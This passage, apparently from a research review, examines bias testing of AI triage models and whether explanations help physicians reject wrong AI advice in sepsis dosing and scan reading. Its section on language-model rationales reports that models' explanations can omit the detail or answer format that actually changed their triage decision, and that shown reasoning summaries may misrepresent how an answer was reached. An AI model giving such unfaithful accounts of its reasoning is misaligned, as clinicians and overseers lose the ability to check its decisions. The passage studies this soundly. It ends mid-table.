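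Adding any text to a record can also change a model's answer. One model that the researchers had trained further for triage changed the level it assigned to 6.3% of children when the record said they spoke English, and to 5.4% when it said they needed an interpreter. The interpreter note might look like a source of bias if compared only with the original record, but its effect was not obviously different from the English note's.

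A model could also pass by ignoring everything the tester adds. To check for this, Aljohani and colleagues added urgent medical facts. When the record included a seizure on arrival, the specially trained model raised the urgency for every child, while the version without the extra training did so for 86%.

If the software allowed it, a physician could run a small version of this test by removing the six visits from the woman's record and rerunning the model. This would show whether the visits changed her triage level, but not whether the model undertriages frequent visitors in general. The physician would also first have to suspect that the visits mattered.

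### Which details change a patient's priority?

Most of these tests show that an answer changed, but not whether the change was a mistake. The experiment by Jarrett and colleagues is valuable because it used pairs of real patients with known outcomes. UT Southwestern's *Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases* (2026) reports that the researchers tested three open language models on records from Stanford Medicine and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center. They ran 221,556 comparisons with 18 kinds of added detail.

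Alexander reports that a history of frequent visits caused every model, at both hospitals, to rank some deteriorating patients behind healthier ones. The reversal rates of up to about 9.5% given earlier are the worst for any combination, so the typical effect was smaller. But a reversal is a serious error, because it gives lower priority to the patient who is about to get worse.

The extra damage from stigmatising wording ranged from 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. Some of that gap may come from differences in the facts rather than the tone. "17 visits in the past 12 months" gives different information from the neutral phrase "established patient with multiple chronic conditions", and heroin use that day is a different situation from "opioid use disorder, on maintenance therapy". The practical danger is the same either way, because the added detail moved priority away from the patient who needed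 it.

The influence of wording matters because stigmatising terms appear more often in some groups' notes. *Identifying Patterns of Stigmatizing Language Use in the Safety Net* searched 15 million notes on 851,130 patients. It found that 3.1% of all patients had a note with a stigmatising term, compared with 15.9% of those who had been homeless and 15.3% of those with a drug or alcohol disorder. A model that reacts to such terms could therefore put homeless patients at a disadvantage even if its input doesn't state who is homeless. *Artificial Intolerance* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) also reports that stigmatising language in clinical notes skews language models' decisions.

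Jarrett's finding that race, language and insurance status caused no consistent harm seems to contradict several other studies. Omar and colleagues tested nine language models on 1,000 emergency cases, each with 32 different patient backgrounds, according to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025). In *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, Lee, Shang and colleagues (2026) gave seven models the records of about 190 real emergency patients, varying each record across 12 combinations of sex and race.

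| Study | Details changed | What counted as an effect | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jarrett and colleagues | 18 kinds, including stigma, race and insurance | The patient who later deteriorated lost priority | Up to 9.5% for stigmatising details; nothing consistent for race, language or insurance |
| Omar and colleagues | Race, income, housing, sexuality and others | Different advice on urgency, tests or treatment | More urgent care for Black, homeless and LGBTQIA+ patients |
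| Aljohani and colleagues | One demographic, social or hospital detail at a time | Any change in triage level | Race and language changed 5% to 72% of levels, depending on the model |
| Lee and colleagues | Sex and race together | A difference in average triage level | Differences by sex, larger in some racial groups |
| Zhang | 32 circumstances, worded favourably or unfavourably | A difference in average triage level | Significant for about three-quarters of the circumstances |

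Much of the disagreement comes from what each study counted. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that the models in Omar's study recommended urgent care or invasive procedures *more* often for Black, homeless and LGBTQIA+ patients. Jarrett and colleagues added each detail to the patient who later deteriorated. If a detail made this patient seem more urgent, the patient would still have been correctly ranked first, so the change would not have counted as harmful. A model could therefore show racial differences in Omar's study and still pass Jarrett's test.

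Patients don't always benefit from being treated as more urgent. In Omar's study, LGBTQIA+ patients were about six to seven times as likely as others to get a recommendation for a mental health assessment, with no clinical reason. High-income patients got more recommendations for advanced imaging. A study that measures only the order in which patients are seen can't detect either pattern.

Models differ widely in how they respond to demographic changes. In the test by Aljohani and colleagues, the specially trained model kept the same level for 95% of these changes, while a much larger medical model did so for only 28%. Neither larger size nor medical training reliably helped. All the models had instructions to ignore race, language, insurance and similar details, so telling a model to be fair is not enough. The studies by Zhang and by Lee and colleagues used models that newer ones have since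 replaced, such as GPT-4o mini, so their figures shouldn't replace a test of the system a hospital plans to buy.

Some of the added details may also be medically relevant. Zhang's ambulance sentence mentions a delay in finding transport, while the private-car sentence describes a patient who recognised the symptoms promptly. A delay could matter clinically, so a change in urgency isn't necessarily bias. Lee and colleagues assume that sex should never change a triage level, but acknowledge that it can sometimes justify a different decision. A change caused by race or insurance status is much clearer evidence of bias, because neither should affect how soon a patient with the same symptoms and vital signs needs care.

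Small studies can miss an effect. *The Accuracy and Potential Racial and Ethnic Biases of GPT-4*, from 2023, used 45 written cases and added either "White" or "Black" to each. If race changed 5% of the model's triage decisions, a test of that size would show about two changes. Jarrett's result for race comes from far more comparisons, but it applies only to three models and to race as a stated label. Lee and colleagues cite research in which language models showed covert bias against speakers of African American English. A test that only adds the word "Black" would not reveal that bias.

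Changing the race in a child's record also cannot reveal a bias that the model learned from its training labels. The most stable model in Aljohani's test was trained on triage levels that nurses had assigned. If those nurses underestimated pain in some children, the model may underestimate it wherever pain is described similarly, whether or not the record mentions race. Changing the child's race would then leave the triage level unchanged, and the model would pass the test. To find this bias, an auditor would have to compare the model's triage levels with what later happened to the children in each group.

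## Do explanations help physicians reject wrong or unsafe advice?

In the trial by Jabbour and colleagues, heat maps did little to restore the accuracy that hospital clinicians lost when they saw a biased AI's predictions. Physicians may be better at catching errors that would harm their patient, such as a drug dose far outside the usual range. To test whether explanations help them do so, researchers need an experiment in which the AI is sometimes wrong and some physicians see the same advice without an explanation. Several experiments in intensive care and radiology meet one of these conditions, but few meet both.

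### Drug doses for sepsis

Patients with severe sepsis often need intravenous fluid and a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure by narrowing blood vessels. Too much or too little of either can be fatal, and nobody knows the best doses for an individual patient. An AI that recommends doses could be useful, but its errors are hard to define because physicians disagree about the right doses.

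*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) tested one such system, the AI Clinician, with 86 intensive care doctors. Each doctor read 16 patient records on a computer, the first four for practice, and chose each patient's fluid and vasopressor doses for the next hour. For some patients, the doctors saw only the record. For others, they also saw the doses that similar patients had received, the AI's suggested doses, or the AI's doses with an explanation. Different doctors saw the same patient under different conditions, so the researchers could compare the doses they chose.

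When doctors saw the AI's suggestions, they chose fluid doses that differed by an average of 90 ml an hour from those chosen with the record alone. When the suggestions came with an explanation, the difference was 85 ml an hour. The vasopressor dose changed by 0.05 micrograms per kilogram per minute with or without an explanation. The advice therefore influenced doctors considerably, but the explanation had no measurable additional effect. Doctors spent about 80 seconds on each patient whether or not they had an explanation to read, so they probably didn't study it closely.

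The explanation may not have deserved much attention. The AI Clinician sorts patients into 750 groups with similar measurements and recommends doses for each group as a whole. The explanation listed the five measurements on which the patient was closest to the group's average. This shows why the software put the patient in that group, but not why the doses suit the group. If the breathless woman turned out to have sepsis, the list might include her temperature and sodium because they were typical of the group, but leave out the low blood pressure that was the reason for giving a vasopressor. Several of the doctors said the listed factors seemed physiologically implausible.

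The experiment also can't show whether explanations helped doctors tell good suggestions from bad ones. There were no agreed correct doses, so the researchers could measure only how far doses moved, not whether they improved. If an explanation moved doctors 20 ml further towards good suggestions and 20 ml less towards bad ones, that would be ideal, but the average movement would be unchanged.

Asking doctors whether they found the explanations useful also wouldn't show whether the explanations helped. Doctors rated them about 2 out of 5 on average, and these ratings did not correlate with how closely the doctors followed the explained advice.

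### Dangerous doses in a simulated ward

The same research group then tested advice that was clearly dangerous. Thirty-eight intensive care physicians each assessed six simulated patients with sepsis, in a room with a mannequin, a vital signs monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. They chose doses, saw an AI recommendation on a large screen with four kinds of explanation, and could then change their minds. The explanations were:

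- a sentence on how much better the recommended dose was than the alternatives
- the predicted effect of changing the dose on the risk of death
- a list of the five most important inputs
- the three past cases that had most influenced the AI.

Each physician saw four safe recommendations and two unsafe ones. The researchers wrote the recommendations themselves and made the unsafe ones extreme. One was a large increase in vasopressor for a patient who had an infected, leaking heart valve and already high blood pressure.

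In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) asked the physicians whether they would stop the AI if it were about to give the doses automatically. They said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The first figure rises to 92% if it includes physicians who asked for a senior colleague's opinion.

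Physicians would therefore have let through about 13 of the 76 unsafe recommendations and stopped about 44 of the 152 safe ones. Stopping a safe recommendation may do no harm, since the physician's own dose may be just as good. The unsafe recommendations they let through are more worrying, because the researchers had designed these doses to seem inappropriate to most specialists.

Every physician saw the explanations, so these figures don't show whether the explanations helped. The researchers looked for indirect evidence using eye-tracking glasses, which worked for 19 of the 38 physicians. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (2024), Nagendran, Festor and colleagues reasoned that physicians who use explanations to reject unsafe advice might look at them more when the advice is unsafe. They counted fixations, the moments when the eyes rest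 on one spot. The AI screen as a whole drew an average of 962 fixations when the advice was unsafe and 704 when it was safe. For each explanation, the averages were 94 for unsafe advice and 75 for safe advice, a difference that was not statistically significant.

This result is weaker evidence against explanations than it may seem. The rise from 75 to 94 is about a quarter, and the researchers acknowledge that they had too few physicians to tell a difference of that size from chance. Time spent looking at an explanation is also a poor measure of its usefulness, since physicians can see at a glance that a reason makes no sense.

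A more serious limitation is that each patient's explanations were identical whether the advice was safe or unsafe. They couldn't help physicians tell the two apart, so physicians lost nothing by ignoring them. Real explanations can have this fault, as the earlier sections showed, but a faithful explanation of a bad dose might look different, and the experiment didn't test that.

An explanation could also add little because the doses were so extreme. The physicians had already chosen their own doses, so they immediately noticed a recommendation that was far higher or lower. They were not short of time, and they would probably have accepted more wrong doses if they had been, or if the errors had been moderate.

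Physicians asked colleagues for a second opinion in 57% of unsafe cases, compared with 36% of safe ones, but they did not look back at the chart or monitor any more than usual. Colleagues can also persuade physicians to accept unsafe advice. In one of the two unsafe cases, the nurse was scripted to try up to three times to change the physician's mind, and two junior physicians who had stopped the unsafe dose then accepted it.

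### Correcting poor advice in difficult cases

Less extreme errors are a better test of judgement. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) studied a system whose recommendations looked better than clinicians' actual decisions across 6,928 past patients. But this advantage disappeared in some complex cases, such as patients with abnormal results in several organ systems.

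The researchers then gave 228 US critical care physicians up to six complex cases each, with AI advice for all but one case. Five sepsis experts had already rated every possible treatment, giving the study a standard of correctness that the 2023 dosing experiment lacked. One group saw a single recommended treatment, another saw two or three options to consider, and another saw one to three options to avoid.

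| Advice shown | Optimal decisions if physicians had always followed it | Optimal decisions they actually made |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | | 47.1% |
| One recommended treatment | 31.8% | 56.3% |
| Options to consider | 31.2% | 47.9% |
| Options to avoid | 43.2% | 42.9% |

The single recommendation was optimal less than a third of the time, yet physicians who saw it made optimal decisions in more than half of cases. They did significantly better than physicians who saw options to avoid. Their advantage over physicians working alone was not statistically significant.

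Physicians often improved poor advice by choosing a similar treatment, such as the recommended vasopressor with a little less fluid. When the recommendation was poor, similar treatments were optimal far more often than less similar ones. But physicians also chose the exact recommended treatment more often than they would have without AI (26.8% of the time instead of 8.0%), and this increase did not differ significantly between good and poor advice.

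The experiment did not compare advice with and without an explanation. It does show that physicians who know a task well can correct much poor advice by thinking about the patient, so an explanation is worth having only if it improves on that. Extra material could even make this harder. Sivaraman and colleagues suggest that a single recommendation left physicians more attention for the case itself, while some who saw several options found them confusing. This interpretation of the physicians' comments is plausible, but the researchers did not measure attention directly.

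### Annotated scans for brain haemorrhage

Detecting bleeding in the skull is a better task for measuring errors, because a scan either shows a bleed or it doesn't. A crossover trial published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2026 tested AI advice on this task with 50 radiologists and 75 novices, who were medical trainees and physicians from other specialties. The participants came from 10 countries, according to an earlier account of the research, *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging* (Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues, 2024).

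Each participant read the same 50 head CTs in three separate sessions: once without AI, once with the AI's prediction, and once with the prediction and annotations on the scan. The AI was right on 80% of the scans, so each participant saw wrong advice on about 10. This design meets both conditions for testing an explanation, since it includes wrong advice and compares annotated predictions with plain ones.

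*Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026) gives the main results of the published trial. Correct advice with annotations multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by 1.84 compared with no AI (95% confidence interval 1.49 to 2.28). Someone who would otherwise get 80 of 100 scans right would get about 88 right. The gain was larger for difficult scans with a bleed. Participants were also more confident, and they rated annotated advice as slightly more useful than plain predictions. They read each scan about two seconds faster than without AI, but the difference was not significant.

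However, the odds ratio of 1.84 compares people who received the right answer and a marked scan with people who received neither, so the right answer alone could account for much of the gain. Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues report that the annotations themselves reduced under-reliance and improved performance, particularly on difficult scans with a bleed. This makes sense, because a physician who can't see a small bleed may dismiss the statement "haemorrhage present", but a mark shows them where to look again.

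Neither that abstract nor Yesil's summary gives the size of this advantage over plain predictions, and neither reports that annotations reduced over-reliance. The trial is therefore good evidence that annotations help people accept correct advice, but these accounts provide no evidence that annotations help people reject wrong advice. The 2024 abstract concludes that clinicians need safeguards beyond current explanation methods.

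Annotations may affect how readers respond to the two kinds of wrong advice differently. If the AI reports a bleed that isn't there, a good reader may recognise the annotated spot as a harmless calcium deposit, but a less experienced reader may find the annotation convincing. If the AI misses a bleed, the reader may have no annotation to check, as with heat maps.

### Why under-reliance did more damage

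In the trial, under-reliance on correct advice also reduced performance more than over-reliance on wrong advice did. This may be partly because the AI made about 40 correct predictions and only 10 wrong ones, which gave physicians four times as many chances to make a mistake through under-reliance. For example, a physician who rejected 15% of the correct predictions and followed half of the wrong ones would make six mistakes from under-reliance and five from over-reliance.

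With an AI that was wrong half the time, the same habits would lead to about 4 mistakes from under-reliance and 12 or 13 from over-reliance. The trial's finding therefore applies to fairly accurate systems. It also doesn't show which kind of mistake harms patients more.

The same pattern appears in other kinds of diagnosis. *Calibrating Reliance* reports simulations with more than 300 medical professionals in six settings, including knee MRI, spinal X-rays and heart tracings. Participants made a diagnosis, saw the AI's advice and could then revise their answer. The advice raised average accuracy by only 2 percentage points, and ignoring good advice was a more common and serious problem than following bad advice. If this holds in emergency departments, an explanation that only made people follow correct advice more often would still be valuable, although advocates of explanations usually emphasise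 catching errors.

### Emergency clinicians reading head CTs

*Artificial intelligence-assisted reader evaluation in acute CT head interpretation (AI-REACT)* (Novak, Shah and colleagues, 2026) had the most relevant participants. Its 30 NHS clinicians included 15 emergency clinicians, 10 general radiologists and 5 radiographers. They read 150 head CTs from emergency patients, first without AI and then, after a two-week break, with it. Ninety-eight of the scans had a critical abnormality, such as a bleed, a skull fracture or signs of a stroke. The AI, a commercial product called qER, listed its findings and highlighted them on the scan.

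With AI, the readers' sensitivity (the share of abnormal scans they identified) rose from 82.8% to 89.8%, but their specificity (the share of normal scans they called normal) fell from 84.5% to 78.9%. Emergency clinicians' sensitivity rose from 81% to 88%, similar to that of radiologists working without AI. The study's main measure, which combines sensitivity and specificity across different levels of confidence, did not change significantly.

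With these changes, a typical reader would catch about 7 more abnormal scans and raise 3 more false alarms. The trade-off would be less favorable in ordinary practice, where far fewer scans are abnormal than the nearly two-thirds in the study. If 100 of 1,000 emergency scans were abnormal, the same changes would mean about 7 more caught and 50 more false alarms. This could still be worthwhile, since a missed bleed can kill and a radiologist can often correct a false alarm later, but it would create a lot of extra work.

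Novak and colleagues think the readers used the AI as a prompt to look again at areas they might have missed, but weren't good enough at dismissing its false marks. Their results for individual findings fit this. The AI wrongly suggested a stroke in about 30% of the scans without one, and readers using it raised more false alarms for stroke. The AI found only 58% of bleeds within the brain tissue, and readers got no better at detecting those when they used it.

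The study is a warning about AI advice, but it can't show whether the highlighting helped or hurt, because no group saw the list of findings without the highlighted scan. The false marks may have made wrong findings more convincing, or they may have kept readers from accepting even more of them.

Two features of the study could have exaggerated the benefits. Everyone read the scans without AI first, so practice may explain some of the change, including the fall in average reading time from 192 to 173 seconds. Qure.ai, which makes the product, also supported the work, and some of the researchers were its employees. Neither feature would easily explain why specificity fell.

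### Why success with correct advice isn't enough

An experiment on chest X-rays did isolate the effect of annotations. For *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023) recruited 106 radiologists and 117 internal and emergency medicine physicians. Each participant diagnosed eight patients from a short description, an X-ray and written advice. For some patients, the X-ray had an annotation showing the area that supported the advice. The researchers varied whether they described the advice as coming from an AI or a radiologist. The analysis covered six of the patients, because the X-rays of the other two had no annotations to compare.

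Annotations raised the accuracy of the internal and emergency physicians by 5.7 percentage points. Radiologists' accuracy rose by 3.4 points, but the increase was not statistically significant, perhaps because they were already very accurate. On one difficult case, radiologists seemed to benefit substantially too.

Annotations may have helped less when the advice was labelled as coming from an AI. Across all participants, the statistical model implies that annotations multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by 2.3 when the advice had a radiologist's label, but by only about 1.3 when it had an AI's. The difference was not significant, but the 2.3 figure shouldn't be used to estimate what annotations add to AI advice.

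All the advice was correct, so the experiment can't show whether annotations help physicians detect errors. A physician who accepted everything without looking at the X-ray would have scored 100%. The annotations may have helped participants check the advice against the image, or they may only have made the advice more persuasive. Either effect would raise accuracy when all the advice is correct.

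They would have very different effects with an AI that sometimes makes mistakes. Suppose an AI is right for 80 of 100 patients, and annotations make physicians more willing to follow any advice:

| | Plain advice | Annotated advice |
|---|---:|---:|
| Right advice followed (of 80) | 64 | 72 |
| Wrong advice followed (of 20) | 8 | 12 |
| Correct decisions (of 100) | 76 | 80 |

As in the earlier formula, accuracy counts rejecting wrong advice as a correct decision. With the annotations, physicians catch four fewer errors, but their overall accuracy rises by four points because they reject correct advice less often. A trial that reported only accuracy would therefore make the annotations look like a safeguard. A trial that included only correct advice would make them look even better, because physicians follow 90% of that advice with the annotations and 80% without them.

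### What explanations did when the advice was wrong

The experiments that gave acute-care clinicians explanations or annotations leave a large gap where the evidence on error detection should be.

| Experiment | Advice wrong | Same advice without an explanation? | Effect of the explanation on wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nagendran and colleagues, 86 intensive care doctors | No agreed answer | Yes | Not measurable |
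| Festor and colleagues, 38 intensive care physicians | One-third | No | Unknown |
| Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues, 125 radiologists and novices | One-fifth | Yes | No reported reduction in over-reliance |
| Novak and colleagues, 30 NHS clinicians | Varied by finding | No | Unknown |
| Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 223 physicians | Never | Yes | Not tested |

Studies from other fields are not very encouraging. Nagendran and colleagues cite an experiment on choosing antidepressants, in which explanations did not stop clinicians from following deliberately poor recommendations. They also cite an experiment by Shafti and colleagues, in which AI advice influenced non-clinicians more when it came with an explanation, but the quality of the explanation made no difference. Participants may have treated the presence of an explanation as a sign that the advice was reliable.

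That would be a serious problem in a hospital, because software can produce an explanation for every output. It would also fit the results from the annotated scans, where explanations clearly helped people accept correct advice. But neither finding proves that physicians respond this way. They know much more about their patients than volunteers know about an unfamiliar task, so they might notice a poor explanation more easily.

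The size of the error probably matters as well. In the simulated ward, physicians accepted some doses that most specialists would reject. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a breast imaging study with subtler errors. Radiologists read scans without AI, with AI, and with AI plus Grad-CAM heat maps, at least a month apart. Without telling them, the researchers changed 30% of the AI's recommendations by one category on a scale similar to the one radiologists use to grade suspicion of cancer. According to the article's headline, AI can make an error more persuasive, but this alone doesn't show how much the heat maps contributed. The design is still useful because an explanation can reveal more when an error is small and plausible than when it is absurd.

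### How far the results apply to emergency physicians

Trials that gave emergency physicians wrong advice both with and without an explanation are hard to find. The chest X-ray experiment comes closest, but it grouped emergency physicians with internal medicine physicians and used only correct advice. The NHS study included wrong advice but did not compare results with and without the highlighting.

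Intensive care physicians routinely set fluid and vasopressor treatment for sepsis, and in the simulated ward they chose a dose before they saw the AI's. This gave them something to compare with the recommendation. An emergency physician who has just met the breathless woman may have no firm opinion yet, which could make a wrong suggestion harder to reject. Physicians in the simulation stopped 83% of unsafe doses, but emergency physicians would therefore probably catch a smaller share of ordinary errors.

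The scan studies apply more directly, because emergency physicians often read images without a radiologist's training. They may gain more than radiologists from an annotation that points to a real abnormality, as the non-radiologists did with chest X-rays, but they may also be less able to recognise a false annotation. In the NHS study, emergency clinicians' specificity for stroke fell when they used AI.

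Testing this properly would not require an enormous trial. Suppose emergency physicians reject half of an AI's wrong outputs without an explanation and 60% with a useful one. Researchers would need nearly 400 decisions about wrong advice in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. If each physician saw five wrong outputs among a larger number of correct ones, each group would need about 80 physicians, and somewhat more because one person's decisions tend to resemble each other. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues recruited 117 internal and emergency physicians for a single online experiment, so a trial of this size looks feasible. It should use explanations from a real model, because those in the simulated ward couldn't change when the advice became unsafe.

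## Do written explanations from language models help physicians or mislead them?

In the experiments so far, physicians saw a marked scan, a list of factors or a sentence about a dose, but a language model can write out a whole argument. For the breathless woman, it might write that her fever and cough suggest pneumonia, and that a clot is unlikely because her heart rate is normal. Her physician can check both statements against the chart, which isn't possible with a red patch on an X-ray. But a fluent argument can also make a wrong diagnosis more convincing, and it may reflect little of how the model reached that diagnosis.

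### How a model writes a rationale

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it calculates a probability for every possible next token from all the text so far, then picks one of the likelier ones. It writes a rationale for its answer in the same way, so the rationale is a likely continuation of the earlier text, not a record of the calculation that produced the answer.

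A language model writes a chain-of-thought explanation before its diagnosis, then calculates the diagnosis from both the explanation and the patient's record. The written steps can therefore influence the diagnosis, and they often improve it. But words in the record, such as "six visits this year", can also affect the diagnosis directly, even if no written step mentions them.

Other systems make the diagnosis first, so the rationale can't have affected it. *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) used a chest X-ray system of this kind. The system predicts a finding, such as pneumonia, and then writes a justification to fit the image and that finding, even if the finding is wrong.

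Sometimes one model explains another's output. In a skin disease experiment by Xu and colleagues, an image model made the diagnosis and GPT-4V, a language model that can read images, wrote the explanation. GPT-4V could describe the skin and give reasons for the diagnosis, but it couldn't report how the image model had reached it.

Reasoning models write a long working text before they answer. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) notes that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic seem to show users a summary of this text instead of the text itself. It also cites evidence that the full text doesn't faithfully represent the model's calculation, and that it can lead to correct answers even when it makes no sense to a reader. The summary may therefore seem clear to a physician and still misrepresent how the model reached its answer.

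### Testing for reasons the text leaves out

Researchers can test faithfulness by extending the counterfactual test described earlier. When changing one detail changes the model's answer, they check whether the rationale mentions that detail. Suppose adding "six visits this year" again moves the breathless woman from triage level II to level III. If the new rationale cites her normal heart rate and mild pain but not the visits, it has left out the detail that changed her priority. The added detail can also be a hint, such as a note that a colleague suspects a panic attack.

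Over many patients, the result is a simple proportion:

mention rate = (changed answers whose rationale mentions the detail) / (all changed answers)

If the visits change the level for 24 of 200 invented patients, and the rationale mentions the visits for 6 of those 24, the mention rate is 25%. A physician reading the other 18 rationales could not tell from them that the visits had changed the level.

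The researcher again has to repeat each run to rule out random changes. A rationale can also mention the visits without presenting them as a reason, so searching for the word "visits" would overstate faithfulness. The test covers only the details that somebody thought to change. A complementary test edits the rationale itself. Suppose a step says that the patient's oxygen is low. If the diagnosis stays the same when the researcher changes "low" to "normal", the model probably wasn't relying on that step.

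*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) contains the first half of the hint test. The researchers tested OpenAI's ChatGPT Health on written cases. Thirty cases were borderline, meaning physicians accepted either of two neighbouring triage levels. Some versions of these cases included an added remark, such as a comment from someone playing down the symptoms. The triage level shifted in 13.3% of responses to cases with a remark and 3.3% of responses to cases without one. About half of all the shifts were towards less urgent care.

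To complete the test, someone would need to count how many of the explanations for shifted responses mention the remark. The supplementary tables of *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* don't include that count, but it should be easy to make because the researchers released their data.

The answer format can affect a model's recommendation even more than a remark can, and a clinical rationale is unlikely to mention it. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave five models the same asthma case 25 times in each of two formats. Gemini 3.1 Pro never recommended emergency care when it had to choose a letter from A to D, but did so all 25 times when it could answer in prose. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care 4 times in the letter format and 25 times in prose, while two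 Claude models recommended it every time in both formats.

If a model that chose the lower letter had then explained its choice by listing the patient's reassuring symptoms, the explanation would have left out the format, even though the format had changed the answer. Fraile Navarro and colleagues also describe an earlier study of three small open models, in which internal features linked to medical content were active while the models processed the patient's story but inactive when they chose the letter. The models were much weaker than current ones, but this is fairly direct evidence that a model can represent the medical facts without using them in its choice.

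### A danger sign beside advice to wait

Ramaswamy and colleagues did find some responses in which ChatGPT Health named a danger sign in its explanation but gave advice that didn't reflect it. They gave it 60 cases in 16 versions each, and asked for an explanation, then a triage level, then a confidence score. Physicians had classified four cases as clear emergencies, two of worsening asthma and two of diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin makes the blood dangerously acidic. ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency in 33 of the 64 responses to these cases (51.6%, rounded to 52% earlier).

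The asthma patient had been wheezing for 12 hours despite using a rescue inhaler four times, and had a raised carbon dioxide level, which can mean that someone is getting too tired to breathe properly. One explanation called this "an early sign you're not ventilating" well, but then noted that the patient could still speak in full sentences and advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. In the other emergency, several explanations correctly identified "early or mild" ketoacidosis, which needs emergency treatment even when it is mild, but the advice was the same.

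Adding test results sometimes made ChatGPT Health's advice worse. When the ketoacidosis case included only symptoms and history, all 16 responses recommended going to the emergency department. When it also included vital signs and blood results, 5 of 16 responses recommended care that was not urgent enough, and some of the explanations cited the patient's normal potassium and kidney function as reassuring.

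Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) rightly presents these mismatches as a danger to patients. They are also the best argument for giving physicians written explanations. The letter C alone would hide the error, but a physician who reads "ketoacidosis" beside "within 24–48 hours" should see immediately that something is wrong. A patient who doesn't know that ketoacidosis is an emergency may notice only the reassuring tone.

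The 51.6% figure is a poor guide to how often this happens because it comes from only two conditions, and asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. ChatGPT Health was right in all 128 responses to four textbook emergencies, including stroke and meningitis. Fraile Navarro and colleagues ran the original wording of the four emergency cases through six other models, and 8 of 48 responses were too low, all for the asthma case without test results.

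Letting the models answer in prose did not solve the problem. Half of the prose answers to these four cases were scored as not urgent enough, but they all recommended same-day care. Many prose answers also told patients to seek emergency care if a further check gave a worrying result. How often a model misses an emergency therefore depends partly on how researchers convert its advice into a letter rating.

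Readers can't rely on a model's stated confidence to warn them of errors either. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) asked chatbots for a rationale and a confidence rating with each answer. Confidence was high in 95.6% of ratings, including those for all 23 emergencies that the chatbots undertriaged.

### Radiologists and step-by-step reasoning

The strongest evidence in favour of written reasoning comes from Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They recruited 101 US radiologists with an average of 13.6 years of medical experience. Each diagnosed 20 published cases from a short description and one or more CT or MRI images, typing the diagnosis instead of choosing from a list, for a total of 2,020 assessments.

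The researchers randomly assigned the radiologists to four groups. One group worked without AI, and the other three each saw GPT-4's output in a different format: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, or step-by-step reasoning that led to one diagnosis. The researchers left GPT-4's mistakes in the output.

| Format | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI, in points | Wrong diagnoses followed, correct explanation | Wrong diagnoses followed, incorrect explanation |
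|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Bare answer | 75% | 5.0 | 25.0% | 30.6% |
| Five diagnoses | 65% | 2.5 | 63.3% | 80.0% |
| Step by step | 80% | 12.2 | No such cases | 30.4% |

The 65% for the list counts only GPT-4's first choice. The correct diagnosis appeared somewhere in the list for 80% of cases.

Only the step-by-step group did significantly better than the group without AI. It also beat the bare-answer group by 7.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 14.2) and the list group by 9.7 points.

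Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct GPT-4's errors, but the last two columns support this only in comparison with the list. Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with step-by-step reasoning (30%) as with a bare answer (28%). The group sizes imply counts of 28 of 92 and 34 of 120. The difference was clearer for correct diagnoses, which they accepted 91% to 94% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 81% to 90% with a bare answer, depending on whether the explanation was also correct.

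GPT-4 was also right more often when it reasoned step by step, in 16 of the 20 cases instead of 15. One more correct answer from GPT-4 can raise a radiologist's score by as much as 5 points, so it could account for much of the 7.2-point advantage.

The researchers tried to separate the effect of the format from the effect of GPT-4's accuracy. When they adjusted for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct, radiologists' odds of a correct diagnosis were still about 1.7 times as high with the step-by-step format as with the bare answer. But the advantage was no longer significant when they kept only the cases in which GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format. Radiologists got about 94% of those cases right with the step-by-step format, 90% with the bare answer and 96% with the list.

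The researchers point out that this second check removes the cases in which AI support made the most difference. It also leaves less data, so it could easily miss a real benefit. Still, together with the figures on wrong diagnoses, the check suggests that much of the gain came from better answers and greater willingness to accept them. Both are useful to a hospital, but they are different from catching errors.

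GPT-4 alone also outperformed every group of radiologists, so those who saw the step-by-step output would have scored higher on average by copying it. This comparison has limited clinical meaning because the cases were published puzzles. The radiologists also had as long as they liked for each case, which an emergency physician cannot count on.

### Skin diagnoses by physicians and lay people

*Divergent impacts of explainable AI for dermatological diagnosis* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, August 2026) reports results that seem to suggest the opposite. In one experiment, 623 lay people judged whether skin marks were melanoma or harmless moles. In the other, 153 primary care physicians diagnosed a wider range of skin diseases from photographs. Participants saw the AI's prediction and confidence alone, or with a heat map, similar images or an explanation written by GPT-4V.

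The 2025 preprint, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, gives the changes in lay people's accuracy in percentage points:

| What lay people saw | AI right | AI wrong | Overall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Prediction only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
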